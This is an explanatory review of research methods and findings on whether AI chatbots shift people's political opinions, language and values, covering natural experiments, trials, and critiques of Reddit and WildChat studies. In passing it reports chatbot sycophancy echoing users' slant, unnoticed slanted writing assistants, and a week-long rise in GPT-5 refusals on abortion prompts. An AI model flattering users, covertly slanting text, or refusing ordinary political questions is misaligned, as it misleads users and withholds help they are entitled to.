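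Fox News raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points where it was available. Across the whole country, this came to 0.15 to 0.2 points, or about 200,000 votes. That nationwide effect was about a twentieth of the overall 3.5-point swing to the Republicans in the towns studied. A national survey could not have isolated an effect this small.

DellaVigna and Kaplan also checked whether towns that later got the channel were already moving towards the Republicans relative to other towns. They found no such difference between 1988 and 1992 or between 1992 and 1996, when Fox News didn't exist. This strongly supports the parallel-trends assumption. However, an earlier draft of the paper found no effect of Fox News, which shows how much small estimates can depend on the data and methods.

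Facebook provided a similar opportunity because it opened to US colleges one after another between February 2004 and September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) matched the launch dates at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a student health survey and found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations.

That study didn't measure political opinions, but its design has a big advantage over paying individuals to use or leave a platform, because when a whole campus joins, the estimate includes students' effects on one another. Students also had few close substitutes for Facebook at the time, so a college without access was a real comparison group.

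Both studies benefited from slow, uneven launches and from existing, frequent measurements. ChatGPT, by contrast, became available in most countries on the same day, and most values surveys run only every few years.

### Staggered launches of AI tools

Individual AI products sometimes reach different places at different times. Change.org, a petition website, gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to an AI writing tool in October 2023, eleven weeks before users in Australia got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used this gap and a dataset of 1.5 million petitions to estimate the tool's effects.

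Petitions in Australia and the other countries had followed similar trends before the built-in AI tool arrived. The tool made the typical petition 49% longer and made petitions more alike, but didn't help them attract comments or signatures. Australians could still use ChatGPT on another website, so the study estimated the effect of adding a built-in tool rather than of AI as a whole.

Eleven weeks was long enough to detect a change in writing because more than half of the petitions written with access to the tool were AI-generated. That period would probably be too short to detect a gradual change in the political opinions of people who read or write petitions, and few surveys would have measured those opinions in exactly those weeks.

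Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results, also launched in stages, starting with the United States in May 2024. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) used this staggered launch to compare about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German versions, and a similar number with their French versions. But an article's language only roughly indicates whether its readers had access to the summaries. Many people who read English Wikipedia live outside the United States, and the researchers avoided Spanish as a comparison partly because many Americans speak it.

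When an AI product launches in stages, the "before" period can also include people who already have it. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) studied how AI Overviews affected discussion on Reddit, using the international expansion in August 2024 as the starting date. However, many Reddit users are American, and the summaries had been available in the US since May. The estimated increase in comments was 12.0% with the August date and 10.1% with the May date. The choice of date didn't change the conclusion here, but it might if the effect were small, as an effect on opinion could be.

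### Bans and outages

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 and lifted the ban in late April. Researchers could in principle compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries, but two analyses of the ban's effect on programmers show that the results of such comparisons can be fragile.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software fell by about 50% for two business days and then recovered. They replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users. It found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, but less experienced ones became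 about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days. The two versions used different samples and measures of output, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the main result changed from a large loss to a gain for some users.

The ban was also easy to get round. Italians increased their use of tools that disguise a user's location, and rival chatbots remained available.

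A ban is even less suited to studying opinions. If a chatbot changed someone's mind in February, blocking the chatbot in April wouldn't necessarily change it back. Switching off X's algorithm had no detectable effect on the opinions of people who regularly used it, even though switching it on had changed the opinions of people new to it. An outage of a few hours has the same problem, although its timing is unlikely to depend on politics.

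### Abrupt model updates

When a company changes its model overnight, millions of people may start getting different answers to the same questions. They didn't choose the change and may not notice it, so selection is less of a problem than when comparing users with non-users. Researchers could survey people just before and after the update, on topics where the model's answers changed and topics where they didn't.

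To attribute a change in public opinion to AI, researchers would need to know when a company changed its AI answers and which answers were affected. Aral and colleagues found the jump in AI answers to Covid searches only because they had run the same searches a year earlier, and they note that companies rarely announce such decisions. Two measurements a year apart can't give the exact date. Even with the date, the effect of one day's answers might be far too small for a survey to detect, and waiting for it to build up would give other events time to affect opinion too.

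### What months of exposure cost to study

Random assignment would deal with selection and reverse causation, and a trial that lasted for months could show whether effects build up. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month randomized trial of 600 to 900 people. Some would get an ordinary chatbot, some would get a chatbot instructed to present several perspectives, and the rest would have no access to the study's chatbot.

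The proposal acknowledges that people might not use the chatbot they are given, and that the control group might use other AI tools. Both would shrink the measured effect, because

$$\text{effect of access} = \text{effect of use} \times \text{extra share of people who use AI}.$$

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a trial with customer service staff at the Chinese company Alibaba, estimated that the effects of using an AI assistant were about four times the effects of having access to it.

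If six months of chatbot use moves opinion by 2 points, and 90% of people given free access use a chatbot compared with 50% of the control group, the two groups would differ by only 0.8 points. With 300 people in each group, a standard deviation of 30 and a correlation of 0.6 between people's first and last answers, a trial could reliably detect differences of about 5.5 points or more. Detecting 0.8 points would take about 14,000 people per group.

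An experiment with social media creators gives an idea of the practical demands of such research. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged many of them to follow five creators from August to December 2024. Some were to follow progressive political creators, and others progressive creators who mostly avoided politics. A placebo group was to follow creators who had nothing to do with politics.

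Recommendations alone had only a modest effect on what people watched. The researchers also tried paying people $1 for each creator they followed, but a quiz every two weeks worked best, with $20 for getting at least four of five questions right. They therefore based their main results on the quiz groups, which had about 360 people each. Participants won the prize 63% of the time, so nine quizzes cost about $113 per person, or roughly $120,000 for the three groups, not counting surveys, recruitment and other payments.

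Shortly before the election, policy positions in the two progressive groups were about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than in the placebo group. A quarter of participants had dropped out by the final survey in January, leaving about 270 people in each group with quizzes. A simple comparison of two groups that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.24 standard deviations or more. The researchers could detect smaller differences by adjusting for people's earlier answers, but the effects were still small for a study of this size.

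The payments themselves also had an effect. People who were given quizzes spent about 10% more time on social media, and the placebo group became more conservative than people who had no encouragement. Chmel and colleagues think this was because a fairly liberal group of participants spent more time on platforms where right-leaning content was doing well. A trial that pays people to use a chatbot could have similar side effects, so it would also need a placebo group, such as people paid to use a chatbot only for recipes or travel.

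Existing chatbot trials are mostly short. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe trials that lasted three to twelve weeks and measured outcomes such as loneliness and attachment to the chatbot. They warn that people may behave differently when they know researchers are recording their conversations. Simulated users would avoid this problem and wouldn't drop out, but current simulations become unrealistic over long periods and can't show how real voters would react.

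### Linking opinions to usage logs

Usage logs can show what someone asked, what the chatbot replied and when. Combined with a panel survey, they could show whether an opinion changed before or after the person started asking about the topic.

However, people choose what to ask an AI about, so logs alone can't establish that the AI changed their opinions. Someone who asks ten questions about gun control may be about to change their mind anyway, perhaps because of a shooting in the news.

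People may also refuse to share their data. Chmel and colleagues offered $5 for participants' YouTube histories, and 1,149 people accepted, about a third of those who finished the study. They also received 466 TikTok files, but only 119 included a viewing history. People might be even less willing to share chatbot conversations, which can include medical and personal problems. Researchers could reduce this concern by collecting only the topic of each question, as the proposed six-month trial would do by default, but then they couldn't measure the slant of the replies.

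### When almost everyone is exposed

Few countries still lack AI search and could serve as a comparison group. Aral and colleagues found AI Overviews in 7 countries in 2024 and in 229 of the 243 countries and territories they tested in 2025. The exceptions included France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba. A study that used France as its comparison would have to assume that, without AI Overviews, opinion elsewhere would have moved in parallel with French opinion, despite France's own elections and protests. French people could also still use chatbots.

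As AI use spreads within a country, the remaining non-users become less typical of the population. If 95% of people use AI, the other 5% may be much older, poorer or more suspicious of technology than everyone else. They will also read articles that other people wrote with AI. For both reasons, they are a poor guide to what the country would have been like without AI.

Researchers can compare heavier with lighter exposure instead. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compared courses where students could more easily have AI do their work with courses where this was harder, before and after ChatGPT's release. A study of opinions could compare topics on which people often consult AI with topics on which they rarely do. But this comparison can't detect an effect shared by both sets of topics. If AI moved opinion by 3 points on the first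 set and 2 points on the second, the comparison would show only the 1-point difference.

AI companies hold much of the data that would help researchers attribute a change in opinion to AI. Mitchell and colleagues say the companies own most long-term records of real chatbot use. A dated history of every model update, with samples of the model's political answers before and after, would let outside researchers look for changes in opinion around the time of each update. Records of the companies' own tests could be even more useful, because companies often try a new version on some users first. Change.org tested its writing tool this way for 26 weeks, but Corpus and colleagues had to leave those weeks out of their analysis because they didn't know which users had access.

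A company could keep a random group of users on the old model for several months, then invite both groups to the same opinion survey. With hundreds of thousands of participants, it could detect a difference of even a fraction of a point. But this would measure only the effect of the update, not the effect of using AI at all, because both groups would still be using it.

Like the experiments on social media feeds, it would also leave out most spillovers. Updating the model in randomly chosen cities would capture the spillovers within each city, much as the Facebook launches did within each college. It would still miss the influence of national newspapers and politicians who use the new model, because their words reach every city.

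## What have studies of real-world data found so far?

Studies of real-world data show that AI has changed the way many people write, and probably some of the words they use in speech. None has shown that AI changed a population's values or political opinions. One large study reported that liberals and conservatives on Reddit moved further apart after ChatGPT's release, but its figures suggest that this result comes mostly from how the researchers labelled people.

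### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

Wang and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, analysed 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They scored each comment's vocabulary on a scale from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). Phrases that Republicans in Congress used more often in 2021, such as "illegal immigrants" and "gas prices", raised the score, and phrases that Democrats used more often, such as "gun violence", lowered it. They classified authors as liberal if their average score from June through November 2021 was below zero and conservative if it was above zero.

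The researchers couldn't see who used AI, so they measured how comments' political scores changed in the winter after ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and subtracted the change after the same date in 2021. Liberal authors' comments became 0.0030 points more liberal by this measure, and conservative authors' comments 0.0026 points more conservative. The researchers say these shifts are enough to move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% of its group. That is only because so many comments score close to zero. The shifts are 0.09 and 0.07 standard deviations.

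To check whether something else was responsible, Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with three false release dates: a year earlier, six months earlier, and the day of the midterms, 8 November 2022. Liberals and conservatives didn't move apart at any of these dates. They conclude that neither an existing trend nor the midterms explains the result.

### A problem with the comparison year

Adding up the study's published coefficients gives the change in the average score after 30 November in each of three winters:

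| | 2020–21 | 2021–22 | 2022–23 (ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal authors | −0.0003 | +0.0029 | −0.0001 |
| Conservative authors | −0.0001 | −0.0029 | −0.0003 |

Neither group moved much in the winter ChatGPT came out. The winter before was unusual because both groups moved towards the centre.

The most likely explanation is regression to the mean, which may also have affected the Hong Kong study of moral judgements. Someone who happened to mention gas prices a few times in autumn 2021 would be labelled "conservative". The labelling period ended at the start of December, and their comments after that would tend to drift back to normal. By autumn 2022 this drift had already happened, so there was no similar drift that winter. Subtracting the first winter's change from the second's then makes it look as if ChatGPT had pushed the two sides apart.

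The tests with false release dates support this explanation. With the date moved back a year, a sound design should give effects of roughly zero, but the test gave 0.0033 and 0.0030, slightly larger than the main result and in the opposite direction. The effects were much smaller in the midterm test, where the comparison dates all fall inside the labelling period.

The apparent polarisation was also about four times as large among people who rarely commented. An average based on a handful of comments is noisier, so it regresses more towards the mean. Wang and colleagues take the larger effect as a sign of AI use, because these people's comments also became longer and more predictable relative to the year before. But in the winter when ChatGPT was released, the length of their comments changed by less than 0.2 words, and an AI detector rated them as slightly more human than before.

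Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found a change from the previous winter's pattern rather than an absolute divergence. Labelling authors by comments they wrote well before both winters would show whether any of the effect remains.

### Echoes and politeness

The researchers also compared replies with the posts they answered. Replies that a detector rated as probably AI-assisted shifted more than other replies from their author's usual score towards the slant of the post. A liberal would sound more liberal when answering a liberal, and more moderate when answering a conservative. Because the first effect was stronger, the researchers concluded that AI increased polarisation overall. This pattern would fit the sycophancy that experimenters have measured in chatbots.

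The detector seems to be poor at finding AI text. It gave the average comment only a 29% chance of being written by a human, although ChatGPT didn't exist for three-quarters of the period. One commenter openly pasted in ChatGPT's answer to a question about Republicans, and the detector rated that comment as more human than at least a quarter of the others. The researchers classed the 30% of comments with the lowest scores as AI-assisted. These comments are longer on average, which gives them more room to repeat phrases from the post. It would be useful to check whether comments with equally low scores echoed posts just as much in 2021, before ChatGPT's release.

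The slant scores are also doubtful. At least half of all comments scored exactly zero. When the researchers compared their scores with seven other automated measures of political slant, the highest correlation was about 0.03.

The finding on politeness holds up better, because comments did become less hostile in the winter of ChatGPT's release. But hostility fell by only about 0.03 standard deviations, and toxicity (rude or abusive language) by less than 0.01. The midterms are a plausible cause. There was an election campaign in autumn 2022 but not in autumn 2021, so people may have calmed down after the vote. The published tests with false dates cover only slant, not politeness.

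Hostility also fell in comments that the detector classed as human-written, and it fell more among frequent commenters, who showed little sign of using AI. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-assisted comments set a tone that other people copied. The end of an election campaign would produce the same pattern without any AI.

The researchers stress that even a perfect measure of comments wouldn't measure beliefs. Someone who lets ChatGPT polish a reply may post a more liberal comment without changing their own views.

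### A loop between people and models

Developers train language models on what people write, and people then read what the models write. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that this loop could gradually narrow the range of ideas in a population until people settle on beliefs that are hard to change, even if they are false.

They start with a mathematical model in which one AI and a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes their own noisy measurements and tells the AI what they believe. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, which each person treats as independent evidence. But it isn't independent, because their own belief is already in it. They count the same evidence twice, become too confident, and pass that confidence back to the AI. The group ends up certain of a wrong answer if

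$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1,$$

where $N-1$ is the number of people, $\lambda_1$ is the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and $\lambda_2$ is the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself.

With 100 people, the group locks in if both weights are slightly above 0.1. The threshold would be much lower for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but an AI that learns from more people presumably gives each of them less weight. If the AI gave each of the 100 people a weight of 0.01, the group would lock in only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. The model also leaves out conversations between people and anything the AI learns from other sources.

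Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 artificial people played by a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each held an opinion on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round they consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions and was played by the same model. On all four questions, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. This shows that the loop can work in principle, but the researchers had told the artificial people how far to trust the authority, and nothing from outside the group ever contradicted it.

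### Did new versions of GPT narrow what people talked about?

Like Zu, Qiu and colleagues studied real users through WildChat, a collection of conversations from a free ChatGPT service. Their version had 837,989 conversations over about a year. They used a language model to extract concepts from the conversations, then arranged the concepts in a tree, grouping specific ones into ever broader clusters. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

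Their main measure of diversity takes pairs of concepts at random and finds the smallest cluster that contains both:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\log\left(\text{average of } \dfrac{\text{size of tree}}{\text{size of smallest shared cluster}}\right)}{\log(\text{size of tree})}.$$

Suppose the tree has a million concepts. If each pair shares only the whole tree, the concepts are unrelated and $D$ is 1. If each pair shares a cluster of 1,000 concepts, the ratio is 1,000 and $D$ is 0.5. If people mention only one concept, $D$ is 0.

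The researchers could test three dates on which the service switched to a new version of GPT. Each time, the trend in the diversity of users' value-related concepts bent downwards. Other measures of diversity mostly showed the same pattern for two of the updates but gave mixed results for the third. Over the whole year, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5, which is some evidence against the idea that the loop narrows everyone's thinking.

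The method assumes that other influences on diversity change smoothly, so that a sudden bend must come from the update. But an update can also change who uses a service and what they use it for. If a new version is better at writing fiction, for example, it may attract people who write many similar stories about religion. The diversity of concepts would then fall even though nobody's beliefs had changed.

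There is some evidence that patterns of use matter. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations, about 12% of the total, because they began almost identically to many others and probably came mostly from automated programs. When the researchers put these conversations back, the evidence for their hypotheses became stronger. Automated programs don't have values, so the added evidence can't come from people's ideas narrowing.

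Qiu and colleagues also followed some of the heaviest users individually, which largely rules out a change in who was using the service as the explanation. Diversity fell on all six measures after updates, but only two of the drops were statistically significant, and the drop on the main measure was not ($p = 0.07$, 181 people). This analysis also can't rule out that the same people started using the chatbot for different things.

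Messages also depend on the conversation, so if a new version gives narrower answers, people's follow-up questions will probably be narrower too, even if their views haven't changed. A bend at an update also doesn't show that the new version had learned from earlier users' beliefs, which is the other half of the loop. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. They suggest randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

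### AI's favourite words

The clearest real-world trace of AI is in language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that authors used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts added to PubMed, a medical research database, in 2024. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) found that by 2026, over 15% of motions in the UK parliament and over 9% in the Swedish parliament contained at least one paragraph it identified as AI-generated.

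Written text can't show whether people have absorbed a model's habits, because they may have pasted in its words, so unscripted speech is a better test. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, have since expanded their study to 824,634 podcast episodes of spontaneous conversation. They studied words that GPT models add when they edit human writing, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". To predict how often each word would have been used without ChatGPT, they combined the usage trends of other words that had matched it before ChatGPT's release.

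Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, science and technology podcasts used "delve" about 44% more often than predicted (95% interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words most typical of GPT models, 28 became more common. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates as false release dates, they found no such rise.

In one experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. They were not told that it favored certain words, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed the pattern.

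A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), found a weaker effect. It compared 22 million words of science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022. The use of 20 words associated with AI rose by roughly 23% on average, while their synonyms hardly changed. But six of the 20 words, including "crucial" and "realm", became less common. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the change.

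These studies are good evidence that AI's output reaches people and influences the words they use. They provide very little evidence about values, because people of any political view can start using "delve" without changing their opinions. People also have little reason to resist a new word, whereas friends, a party and years of experience may reinforce their view on abortion.

The later decline of "delve" is another reason for caution. Its use peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below the predicted level in science and technology podcasts. Yakura and colleagues think people began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI, and newer GPT models also used it less. People might also react against a chatbot's political slant if they noticed it, but most users of slanted writing assistants didn't notice the slant.

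Language is also much easier to study than values. Researchers can count words every month in existing recordings, and few events unrelated to AI would make people say "delve" more often.

### Panels that follow the same people

No panel study has yet isolated an effect of chatbot use on people's later political attitudes, though existing ones cover related questions. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) used a Gallup panel of US workers and found that Democrats consistently reported more AI use at work than Republicans. This doesn't show that using AI makes people more likely to be Democrats, because those who use it may already differ politically from those who don't.

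*The next media fueled moral technology panic* linked a panel survey that began shortly after ChatGPT's launch to the content of news reports about ChatGPT. The researchers studied how this coverage affected people's views of ChatGPT, so they didn't examine whether using ChatGPT changed people's political views. A similar design could connect political attitudes to the answers chatbots were giving at the time.

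However, that would require a record of the answers. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, point out that researchers can't find out what a chatbot would have said last year to a question nobody recorded. Their project, AI Watchman, asks models the same questions on hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication, it recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer prompts about abortion. The rise disappeared a week later. Without such a record, researchers who survey a panel every six months wouldn't know about a change like that.

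*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month trial and says that nobody has adequately tested the question in a long field experiment with ordinary AI use.

### Individuals, platforms and populations

A finding about a platform may not hold for the people on it. A forum can become more extreme because its moderates stop posting, even if nobody changes their mind. The studies differ in which of these levels they can address:

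| Study | Individuals | Platform or medium | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Changes in what the same authors wrote, but not in what they believed | Comments by people already active in 2021 | No evidence |
| Qiu and colleagues | Changes in the topics raised by a few hundred heavy users | Range of topics on one free chatbot service | Simulations only |
| Yakura and colleagues | A chatbot's effect on word choice minutes later | Change in English-language podcasts | Indirect evidence of exposure |
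| Bloom and Makridis | Link between party and AI use | Not studied | Partisan gap among US workers |

Even the Reddit study's claim about its platform applies only to some of its users. Wang and colleagues included only people who had commented in the second half of 2021, so that an influx of new users couldn't distort the comparison. This sensible precaution also excluded anyone who joined after ChatGPT's release, including any accounts set up to post AI-written comments.
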